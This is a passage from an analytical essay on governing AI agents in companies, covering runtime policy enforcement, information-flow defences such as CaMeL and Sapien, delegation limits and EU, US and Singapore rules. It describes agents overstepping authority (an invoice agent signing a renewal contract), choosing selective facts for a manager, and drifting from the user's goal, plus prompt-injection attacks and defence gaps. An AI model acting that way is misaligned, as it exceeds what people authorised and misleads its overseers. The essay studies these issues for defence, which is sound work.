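Schneider also warned that a correct monitor may enforce the wrong policy. "No sending after reading" works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of getting a message out, some of which may be buried deep in the system. An agent barred from sending email can still pass on what it read if it can edit a shared document.

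### Five gaps in existing policy engines

Many of the policy engines that companies use today can't express rules that Schneider's theorem permits. Krti Tallam, in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, attributes this to five structural gaps:

- The engines judge one request at a time and have no concept of a plan.
- They check a single identity, usually the latest caller, and ignore the people and agents who passed the task on.
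- They state permissions in absolute terms, so they can't easily give a helper "the planner's permissions, minus these".
- They keep no state, so reading a confidential file has no effect on whether the agent may send an email later.
- They answer only "allow" or "deny", when the company might want to narrow a request, postpone it or undo something already done.

This is a good reason to add new mechanisms but a weak reason to build a separate software stack, because Tallam suggests building the missing parts around the policy languages companies already have. Vendors have also begun to close some of the gaps. Peng and Wu note that Microsoft's and Omnigent's tools both track cumulative spending, and that Omnigent's can return "ask" as well as "allow" or "deny".

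*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) shows that written business rules can cover sequences of actions too. It translates the customer-service rules of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into a logic program. To apply one of these rules when an agent asks to make a change, the engine needs the customer's original payment method from an earlier call. Blocking violations did not reduce the agents' success at their tasks. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds.

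### Following the data

Counting actions works badly for the 200 lookups, because a busy support agent might properly open that many records in a day. A limit high enough to allow this work would also permit a sizeable export. The company forbids compiling the records into a database. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling each piece of data and passing the label on to anything made from it. A file built from 200 customers' records would carry 200 labels, and the control point could block any file with more than, say, 20.

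Language models make this harder. A model that has read all 200 records could use any of them in its next sentence, so everything it writes afterwards has to carry all 200 labels. Designers therefore try to keep data apart, for example by handling each customer in a separate conversation or keeping untrusted material away from the model that makes the plan.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it can't call tools. It can only return values, such as an address, and each value keeps a label that records where it came from and who may read it. A policy checks the labels before every tool call. In the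 email case, a malicious instruction in the outside service's reply could change a value but could not add a step to the program. The policy could also refuse to send anything to an address that came from that reply.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers found much larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapted version of CaMeL for comparison. None of 629 attacks on it succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. These tests used different set-ups, so they don't refute the original figure, but a company could not have relied on losing only seven percentage points.

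Schneider's work helps to explain why a monitor can't enforce a ban on leaks exactly. Whether a secret has leaked depends partly on what the program would have done if the secret had been different, which a monitor can't observe. It must either enforce a stricter rule, which blocks some harmless actions, or miss some leaks. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this type in CaMeL. In their example, a program changes a public variable only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, although its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs about how labels spread, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

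By October 2026, researchers had defences that reduced an agent's usefulness far less. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes a policy for each task before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the user asks to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list. Across four models, agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than undefended agents.

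To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent, and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks misuse tools that the task needs, Sapien ruled out 62–85% and the simple list 22–35%. Sapien's main drawback is that it slows the agent down. With one model on the full Toolathlon benchmark, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it.

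Other recent results support the same conclusion. In one test of *Kairos* (2026), the agent completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 87.0% without it. The system in *Environment Steering* (2026) stopped every attack in the AgentDyn benchmark and completed 61% of the tasks. Nine older defences, including CaMeL, either completed few tasks or let many attacks succeed.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking its whole program before any tool runs. This can cover some rules outside Schneider's limit, such as a requirement that the agent resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens, because the program contains the agent's planned later steps. In a test, their system caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected, because they chose the rules to fall outside what CaMeL can enforce. A plan with the right final step can still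 fail when the agent carries it out.

Without further rules, none of these defences would stop the split payment. Sapien derives its policy from the user's request, so a user who asks the agent to pay a $5,000 invoice will get a policy that allows the payment. The company's cap has to be a separate rule with its own running total.

### Authority that shrinks along the chain

Limits and labels also have to survive when one agent passes work to another. If C₁ to Cₙ are the sets of unexpired permissions along the delegation chain, Tallam's rule, described earlier, leaves the last agent with only the permissions found in all of them:

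C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

An agent with few permissions therefore can't get round its limits by asking a more powerful agent to act on its behalf.

But this does not prevent splitting. An agent that may pay up to $1,000 could pass the same permission to five helpers. No helper has more authority than the agent that created it, but together they can pay $5,000. *Concordat* (2026) avoids this by making an agent divide its budget when it hands over work. An agent with $1,000 that gives $400 to a helper has $600 left, so the helpers' budgets can never add up to more than the original.

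Labels can also get lost when one agent passes a message to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a team of agents that each have CaMeL's protection. The database agent and the agent that coordinates the team receive a malicious instruction in their tool results, and CaMeL correctly treats it as untrusted. But the email agent's planning model then reads the instruction directly, which lets the attacker send out private information. Protecting each agent separately is therefore not enough, and the label has to stay attached to the message. This is difficult with agents from an outside supplier because, according to Forrester, they might not reveal their plans or actions to the company that uses them.

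### Completeness and purpose

These mechanisms help much less with the manager who received selective facts and the agent whose goal drifted. The five tests divide as follows:

| Test | What a control point can do | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Split payment | Keep a running total | Whether to count by invoice or by supplier |
| Bulk export | Count customers or follow labels | How many records amount to an export |
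| Repeated contact | Share one counter among all agents | Which messages count |
| Selective facts | Add known facts from company data | Whether anything important is missing |
| Drifting goal | Check aims that a program can measure | Whether a change of aim serves the user |

In the supplier case, the manager did approve, and the control point can prove it, but the agent chose what the manager would read. If the company's supplier database lists lawsuits and failed audits, the control point can add them to every approval request, so the agent can't leave them out. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) proposes a similar check, which consults the organisation's own data because a model can't reliably spot a violation when the deciding facts are missing from its context.

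This covers only the facts that somebody thought to list. Suppose the supplier's one experienced engineer has just resigned. The manager would want to know, but the database has no field for it. A program can check the rule "include every open lawsuit", but not the rule "include everything that matters", because nobody can recognise a violation of the second rule without understanding the purchase. Schneider's limit is not the obstacle, since the agent breaks the rule at a definite moment, when it submits the request.

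The drifting goal looks easier because "cheapest" can be checked numerically. A program could compare the recommended host with the other compliant quotes and find that it costs 40% more. But a recommendation is text and may never pass through the control point. Tiffany and colleagues had this problem with an AgentDojo attack whose only goal was to make the agent output a particular sentence. That attack accounted for 36% of the successful attacks against Sapien on the benchmark.

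The agent's advice may also not have been bad. A slow migration might cost more than the company would save, and a good human assistant would say so. The agent's mistake was to answer a different question without telling the user, and only the user can say whether they wanted that change. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests detecting drift by comparing an agent's behaviour over many runs with a baseline. That could show that the agent now recommends more expensive hosts than it used to, but not whether those recommendations are right.

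Some drift has a simpler cause that engineers can address, which is that automatic summaries can drop conditions from an agent's instructions. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete files only after a particular verification succeeds, which a summary might shorten to "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". If the control point has the original rule, it can still block the deletion until the verification succeeds, even if the agent's context no longer includes that condition.

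The newest defences also fail on questions of meaning. In 82% of the attacks that Sapien did not rule out on AgentDojo, and 84% on Toolathlon, telling good behaviour from bad depended on what a text meant, such as whether an email faithfully summarised a document. Sapien can ask a language model such questions, but Tiffany and colleagues assumed for the test that an attacker could always fool the model, so these figures are a worst case.

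The split payment, the bulk export and the repeated contacts show that premise 4 is false as written, because no rule about a single action can prevent them. With a small amendment, the premise holds in these cases if the rule for each action can also use a record of what agents have already done. People still have to choose the limits, but they can choose them before the agents start work, and the control point can then apply them to every request. So these cases support the claim that agents need new mechanisms, and they are compatible with the by-product view if "security" includes those mechanisms.

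The selective facts and the drifting goal are better evidence for the separate-discipline view, because they raise questions that security work doesn't cover and that people can't fully settle in advance. Someone has to judge each case, and that person needs to know about purchasing or hosting more than about access control. But the company may not need a new department. Purchasing managers already ask for competing quotes and references because some employees leave out inconvenient facts. If those managers can learn to question an agent's request in the same way, the extension view fits these two tests at least as well.

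Companies can also avoid some dangerous sequences without a rule about sequences, by limiting an agent's permissions. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post by Henri Sirkkavaara on a European Commission forum, describes an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each action is allowed on its own, but together they are a typical pattern of data theft. Remy Wehrung replied that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Sirkkavaara, who develops a tool for checking agents' actions, agreed that the question matters but argued that outsiders can't test the company's answer without a record of how the agent used them. If the company has no good reason for granting all three, removing one would be simpler than tracking labels or keeping a running total.

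## Authority to decide what an agent may do

Remy Wehrung asked why anyone had let one agent read, export and delete data. Somebody had made that decision before the control point checked anything. Under Premise 5, no such decisions are left for governance once every consequential action passes a check and leaves a record. But somebody still has to supply the rules, even if the other premises are all true, meaning that the company's control point misses nothing, its records are genuine and complete enough for an audit, and its rules can take account of everything its agents have already done.

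### Policy and mechanism

Computer scientists separated the choice of a rule from its enforcement in the 1970s, when a team at Carnegie-Mellon University built an operating system called Hydra. The team wanted people to be able to try different kinds of operating system on top of it. Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974), in *HYDRA*, argued that existing systems were hard to adapt partly because their designers had not separated mechanisms from policies. A mechanism is something the system can do, and a policy is a decision about when it should do it. *The Hydra System* gives the example of Hydra's kernel, which can switch the processor from one program to another, while procedures outside the kernel decide which program should run next.

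Cohen and Jefferson's *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* applies the same idea to files. Hydra lets users decide whether a file's creator can later stop other people from reading it. It has one mechanism that revokes permission and another that guarantees nobody can revoke it, and users can build their own rules from these, including one that sends every attempted revocation to binding arbitration. The kernel would enforce any of these rules equally well, so its ability to enforce a rule is no reason to prefer that rule.

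A control point's compliance record doesn't show whether the rule it enforces is a good one. Suppose one company lets its agent email any customer, while another requires a manager's approval for each message. Both could use the same control point and end the year with every email in compliance. Their records wouldn't show which company had the better rule, because each record measures emails only against the rule that company chose.

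Even Hydra did not completely separate policy from mechanism. Levin and colleagues (1975) acknowledge in *Policy/Mechanism Separation in Hydra* that the kernel still made a few policy decisions to settle conflicting requests for physical resources fairly. Cohen and Jefferson point out that the available mechanisms strongly affect which policies people can build. For example, a control point that can only allow or block actions cannot enforce a rule that some emails need approval. An engineer who chooses such a product therefore makes a policy decision, perhaps without noticing.

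Hydra is also weak evidence about who in a company should choose the rules. Wulf and colleagues wanted to leave complex decisions to "the person who should make them", meaning the designer of the higher-level system, another engineer. Their work supports the claim that choosing a rule and enforcing it are separate jobs, but doesn't show that those jobs need people from different professions.

### A renewal that nobody authorised

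OpenAI's guide for security chiefs gives an example of an action that passes every check but still exceeds the agent's authority. An agent that processes invoices detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

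OpenAI compares the agent with an employee and with conventional software. The employee would recognise a new commitment and refer it to someone else, while the software would stop because its fixed rules don't cover renewals. The agent may infer that the renewal is part of its job. That inference is understandable, since the lapse could delay the invoices and an agent that never dealt with obstacles would be much less useful.

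Suppose the service costs $1,200 a year with a minimum term of three years, and the agent may pay approved vendors up to $2,000 per invoice. The control point allows a $1,200 payment to an approved vendor and records no violation, but the company is now committed to paying $3,600. A running total of payments would not have revealed the commitment, because the agent has made only one payment. The limit covered only immediate payments, and nobody had set one for commitments to pay in later years.

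A better rule would have prevented this. A control point could compare each invoice with a purchase order, as the employee in OpenAI's example does, and refuse any payment without one. OpenAI recommends giving the agent authority only for its assigned task and requiring independent approval for a new commitment. For each task, the company can issue a token that states the task's purpose and scope. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials that work only for a particular resource and action. Someone who thinks governance results from securing agents properly can fairly say that the company had written a bad permission and that good security would have fixed it.

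To write a good permission, somebody must decide who may bind the company to a contract. The finance director might forbid all renewals, or might let the agent renew any subscription under $500 because a lapse costs more than an occasional unwanted renewal. The control point could enforce either rule. If it escalates a request, the person who receives the request has to decide whether the company still wants the service. The action record can show how often the company used the service last year, but not whether the service was worth the money.

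### What a perfect record leaves open

A company faces at least six decisions of this kind about an agent. The first is whether to deploy it, which the company must decide before there is any record of the agent's actions. The company could run a trial in which the agent drafts 1,000 emails and employees check them before sending. If they correct 40, the error rate is 4%. The company still has to decide whether 4% is acceptable, whether the employees would have done better by themselves, and whether customers should receive emails written by software.

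The company also has to choose the agent's purpose. OpenAI advises companies to list a business purpose and an accountable owner for every agent. Once the purpose is written down, a good record of the agent's actions can help an auditor judge whether the agent kept to it, but can't establish that the purpose was proper. For example, an agent that reads customers' files to find which customers are most likely to accept a price rise might do exactly what the company intended, even if that purpose is improper.

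A company that knows a risk precisely still has to decide whether to accept it. Suppose the record shows that 3 of the agent's last 10,000 emails disclosed private details. NIST lists four ways to treat a risk like this: reduce it, transfer it (for example, to an insurer), avoid it or accept it. Having a person review every email would take about 333 hours at two minutes each, and the company has to decide whether preventing those three leaks is worth that much work.

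The record helps more in settling who answers for harm, because it can preserve the whole delegation chain. The Trust Graph's essay *Enforceable Authority Without Legitimate Control* shows why this may not be enough. In its hypothetical case, an employee of a British financial firm asks an agent to contact prospects who have shown interest in fixed-income products, such as bonds. The agent emails someone who browsed the firm's website once, and the message breaches the rules on promoting investments. The model's developer blames the firm's configuration. The firm had a guideline against such messages but had set no hard limit, and the platform had left the email tool unrestricted.

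The essay is too optimistic in arguing that a record of the agent's reasoning would let an audit assign responsibility. An accurate record could show where the agent stretched "interest" to cover one visit to a website, but not whether the firm had a duty to set a hard limit or the platform had a duty to restrict the tool by default. A company can reduce the uncertainty by appointing an owner for the agent in advance. The record can include the owner's name only if somebody has made that appointment.

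The company can partly automate the decision to withdraw an agent. It might set the control point to suspend the agent after two confirmed leaks in a month, and the record would show whether the agent had reached that limit, but someone would still have to choose the limit. There are also good reasons to withdraw an agent that has broken no rule, such as customers disliking its letters. OpenAI warns that ending an agent's task may leave a credential valid at another service, and that cancelling the credential does not stop work already under way. It therefore wants companies to write down who responds to an incident and what must happen before the agent can start again.

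Finally, the company has to decide what it owes to the people its agent affects. The customer whose details leaked had no say in the company's policy, so proof that the agent followed it is a poor answer to their complaint. The Trust Graph proposes sorting actions by how easily they can be reversed. Software would automatically undo the easiest, and staff would handle those it could only partly reverse. For irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a stranger, the company would have to arrange compensation before letting the agent act. The record would prove what happened to the customer, which is very important for a claim, but the company would still have to decide how much to pay.

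Premise 5 is therefore false. A perfect record provides useful evidence for most of these decisions, but the company still has to make all of them. A defender of the by-product view could object that companies face the same six decisions when they buy payroll software, and this is largely true. In INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), Dave Chatterjee argues that agents matter less because they add a new category of risk than because they remove a buffer, the person who used to stand between a recommendation and its effect. Without that person, the company has to decide in advance how to handle much of what an employee would have noticed at the time, like the unusual renewal. Agents make these decisions more important and add more cases to consider, but the decisions are familiar.

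### Defining the agent before controlling it

If these decisions come before enforcement, a company that buys a control point before considering its agent's job is working in the wrong order. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, made this criticism in April 2026. It objects to governance applied to a finished system "like a Band-Aid", and it disputes a security vendor's claim that an agent has no fixed set of behaviours, arguing that most agents should have one. It says the company should define success and failure in advance, enforce both in ordinary code, and let the agent call only the services the company has already approved for its job. It argues that an agent can fail without anyone noticing if nobody has defined failure.

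They suggest starting with seven questions, including what the company trusts the system to do and why, what the system may and may not do, and what rights the company has over the data. The sixth question is how the system enforces the answers. Asking the questions in this order would have helped with the subscription, because a list of what the invoice agent may not do would probably have included signing contracts.

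Taken literally, though, the lawyers' advice would remove most of the reason for using an agent. If the company fixes every workflow in advance and lets only ordinary code select the tools, it has built the conventional software in OpenAI's comparison. But the lawyers leave the agent some room for judgement, comparing it to a pilot who decides how to land but can operate only certain switches. On this reading, the company defines the agent's task and limits, and the agent chooses how to work within them. This is close to what OpenAI recommends, and a control point can enforce it.

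The lawyers also think a compliance, procurement or cyber-security lawyer may be the "first and best line of defense" where technical teams don't fully understand the risks. Lawyers stand to benefit from this conclusion, but a lawyer is more likely than a network engineer to notice that a payment creates a contract.

### Privacy as a precedent

People who want agent governance to be a separate field can point to privacy, which developed alongside security and deals with much of the same data. NIST's *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy* calls the two "independent and separate disciplines". Security programmes protect information and systems from unauthorised activity, while privacy programmes manage the risks people face when an organisation processes data about them, even when it is authorised to do so.

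The *NIST Privacy Framework* (Lefkovitz and Boeckl, 2020) explains that privacy risks can arise without any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that security traditionally protects. The resulting harms range from embarrassment and stigma to discrimination, economic loss and physical injury. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a customer's purchase history and email that customer. It infers an illness from the purchases and mentions it in a reminder. No attacker was involved, every permission was valid, and the email went to the right person, but the customer may be distressed that the company worked out the illness.

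The analogy with privacy holds on the points that matter most for premise 5. Privacy and agent governance both deal with harm from authorised actions, so a log with no violations doesn't rule out harm. The people harmed are often outsiders who never agreed to the organisation's rules.

The comparison with privacy fails as an argument for a new profession. Privacy has a fairly definite subject, which is what organisations do with data about people. Agents handle personal data, but they also sign contracts, move money and change software, so the experts a company needs will vary with the task. Privacy professionals also already cover many of the harms that agents cause. A company's privacy staff could deal with both an agent that leaks an email and one that infers a customer's illness, without help from an agent specialist.

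NIST's reasoning can explain why privacy and cybersecurity are different fields, but it didn't create the privacy jobs. NIST only announced its privacy framework in 2018, when companies already employed privacy staff, partly because of their legal duties. IAPP's *A view from DC*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes the framework as one of the most influential documents for the modern profession. NIST also meant the two fields to work together. Lefkovitz and Boeckl describe a privacy framework that has its own governance function but shares the cybersecurity framework's structure, so that organisations could use both, and NIST has since realigned its next version with Cybersecurity Framework 2.0.

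### Secure models that are wrong

Banks offer a different precedent, because they have long managed the risk of being misled by a model separately from the risk of someone attacking it. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, and 5% do. The bank has lent money to people who could not repay it, even if its security records show that only authorised staff used the model, that nobody altered it, and that it calculated all 10,000 scores as designed.

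The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US bank regulators, recommends comparing a model's estimates with what later happened. It also warns that an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it, for example by applying it to a purpose its developers never intended. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to be objective, and the standing in the organisation to get something changed.

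Much of this also applies to agents. The invoice agent worked as designed and extended its purpose on its own. A person with those three qualities might have asked beforehand what it would do when a subscription lapsed. Standing is especially important, because a reviewer who can only add a comment to the record cannot stop an unsuitable agent from being put into use.

The bank's method of checking its model carries over less well to agents. The bank can eventually compare the model's predictions with which borrowers defaulted. A company has no similar test for whether an agent wrote a tactful email or chose the right supplier, although it could check narrower things, such as whether the agent paid the correct amount.

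The regulators didn't extend the guidance to agents either. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and says only that a bank's existing risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for such systems. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, criticizes the regulators for leaving bankers to work out the rest themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, announced plans in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request would not create new rules, as The Daily Record (2026) pointed out in June.

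The precedent also supports separate departments less than it first appears to. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of a model's validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. The *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, describes the new approach as less prescriptive than the 2011 guidance it replaced. The regulators also expect the new approach to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and generally leave smaller banks to their ordinary internal practices. Even in banking, then, the need for specialist model-risk work depends on a bank's size and how heavily it relies on complex models.

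### Security's own governance

The best reply to this is that security has always involved more than enforcement. In 1974, Wulf and colleagues wrote that "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy", which puts the choice of rules inside security and only the mechanisms that enforce them outside it. Security teams write policies, assign owners to systems and ask executives to accept the risks that remain. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 puts this work under Govern, a function added in 2024. The law firm Cooley, in *NIST Unveils Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, describes that addition as the biggest difference from the previous version.

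Govern covers several of the six decisions, so it is wrong to claim that security people ignore them. Organisations that follow it state how much risk they will take, settle roles, responsibilities and authorities, and take account of outside stakeholders' expectations and of privacy and civil liberties obligations. A company that applied it thoroughly to the email agent would have a named owner for the agent, an agreed level of risk and a person with the authority to suspend the agent.

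But Govern is about governing cybersecurity, which is narrower than governing an agent. Its first outcome is that the organisation understands its mission and lets it inform how it manages cyber risk, so somebody else has already chosen the mission. Govern covers only stakeholder expectations about cyber risk, so a customer's wish not to receive letters from software would not obviously count. NIST also says that executives set priorities and the appetite for risk, managers turn these into targets, and technical staff carry them out. Under this arrangement, the security team advises on the decision about the email agent but doesn't make it alone.

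The reply is also inconsistent with the by-product view's central claim, that a company that secures its agents properly gets good governance without separate effort. If security includes choosing the agent's purpose, accepting its risks and compensating the people it harms, then good security includes good governance only by definition, and the company still has to do that work. A company gets a log entry automatically when a control point blocks an email, but it has to make a separate decision about compensation.

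### Distinct questions without a distinct profession

Governing agents raises distinct questions, in the sense that companies can't answer them through enforcement and records alone, though they already ask similar questions about employees, suppliers and software. The case for a distinct profession is much weaker. Privacy specialists and model validators each have a definite subject and methods suited to it, and it is not clear that agent governance has either.

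Chatterjee's article shows how easily people can move from one claim to the other. According to its subtitle, agents require "a New Cybersecurity Discipline". Four of the five capabilities it recommends are narrow permissions, live records of actions, emergency stops and traceable identities, all of which a security team could run. The other is a set of thresholds for when a person must confirm an action, which a security team could also enforce once somebody had chosen them. Chatterjee assigns the hardest choice, which decisions an agent may make unsupervised, to the company's senior executives and says they can't leave the teams that build the agents to decide how much risk to accept. This is a good argument for executive responsibility, but it doesn't establish the need for a new discipline, because companies already have executives.

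A better argument for some kind of specialist is that separate product teams often deploy agents without anyone looking at the company's total exposure, as Chatterjee observes. Each team might make a sensible decision about its own agent while the company takes on more risk than its executives would accept. Somebody has to keep a full list of the agents and notice when the total risk is too high. NIST recommends managing AI risks alongside a company's other risks, which suggests giving the job to people who already compare financial, legal and technical risks.

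Particular cases would still go to people who know the subject, as with the supplier's hidden lawsuit. The renewal needs someone who understands contracts, and the leaked email needs someone who understands privacy. A contracts lawyer may not expect an agent to treat paying for its own tools as part of its job, but the security team is well placed to explain this because it has to write the rule against it.

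## What laws and standards require

Lawmakers and regulators have already made some of these decisions for companies. The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules. It puts duties on providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. Elsewhere, companies that run agents mostly face regulators' guidance and voluntary standards. If a control point's record satisfied all these demands, a company that only wanted to comply would need nothing beyond good security.

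### Which agents the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover them, although the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The Act's duties on logs and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, so whether they apply to an agent depends more on its purpose than on its design.

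A system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU product law, or because it has one of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes among its examples software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that could deny someone a loan. Open-source agents are exempt from much of the Act unless they are high-risk, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

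The agent in the email case, which writes to customers about ordinary business, is probably not high-risk, but an agent that read job applications and decided whom to reject would be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also classify an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promotes them.

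A company can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. If its personnel department used the email agent for job applications, the company could take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Act also has a grace period for older systems, which ends if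 their design changes significantly.

Regulators presume that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies therefore still lack official answers to practical questions such as what a log should contain.

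Other parts of the Act already apply to ordinary agents. Since August 2026, its transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content, so the company may have to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the July regulation softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

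### Logs and the people who watch them

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. Article 12 lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other high-risk systems should record.

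An action record includes much that Article 12 does not expressly require, such as the version of the rule and protection against tampering. But if the control point records only tool calls, the record won't show that a supplier has replaced the agent's model, a change that may be a substantial modification.

Providers must keep the logs that are under their control, a duty that EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* traces to Article 19. *Article 26*, also in the European Commission's edition, similarly requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. If six months suits the purpose and a customer complains in the seventh month, the company may already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

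This duty covers logs that the high-risk system generates. A control point that the company bought separately may not be part of that system, so its record might not count. The safest course is to keep both the system's logs and the control point's record. A separate control point also can't make up for the provider having sold a system that can't log events.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to override the system or stop it in a safe state. A control point can provide the override and much of the stop function, but people may also need a trace to understand a strange email.

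Article 26 also requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the IAPP, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof. The IAPP recommends better evidence, including the reviewer's name and authority to decide, the trigger for intervening and the escalation route. In the email case, the action record could prove that manager 318 approved the message, but not that the manager had been trained or could have refused without getting into trouble.

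Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow its instructions, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

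### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, applies existing duties to AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business, whether employees or software do the work. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the user's intended authority, or take so many steps that their results are hard to trace. It also warns that a general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge needed for a specialised financial task, a problem that recording its actions would not correct.

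FINRA suggests that firms may need supervisory processes specific to each agent's type and scope. It suggests they consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it does. These are suggestions within existing rules, and FINRA is still gathering information. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported in January that FINRA had invited firms to describe how they use agents.

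Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has written a model governance framework specifically for agents. The authority advises limiting each agent's tools by the principle of least privilege, and extending identity management to agents so that a company can track each one and establish who is accountable for it (quoted in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A control point can do all of this except choose the accountable person.

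Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents has ten principles, including auditability, which they define as keeping an agent's decisions and actions reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties. They divide the work as follows:

- Developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. They also build an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them.
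- Deployers adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs, make tampering detectable, and use the data for alerts and incident response.
- Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps their records coherent, including across organisations.

This division helps address a gap in the by-product view, which usually assumes that one company controls everything. A deployer can protect a log but can't add a rejected plan that the developer's software never saved. Recorded reasoning is still a self-report, so an auditor should treat it with caution.

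Bengio and colleagues also conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on records that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. At least one of the laws they cite requires less than this. Article 12 requires automatic recording and "a level of traceability" that suits the system's purpose, but does not explicitly mention tampering or complete chains of decisions.

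In the United States, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. A related project at NIST's cybersecurity centre covers how to identify agents and authorise what they do. The responses to NIST's request for information on agent security also drew on familiar security methods. Bengio and colleagues report that Amazon Web Services proposed using its existing access-management service to enforce least privilege, and that Google proposed running agents on hardware that keeps data encrypted even while a program uses it.

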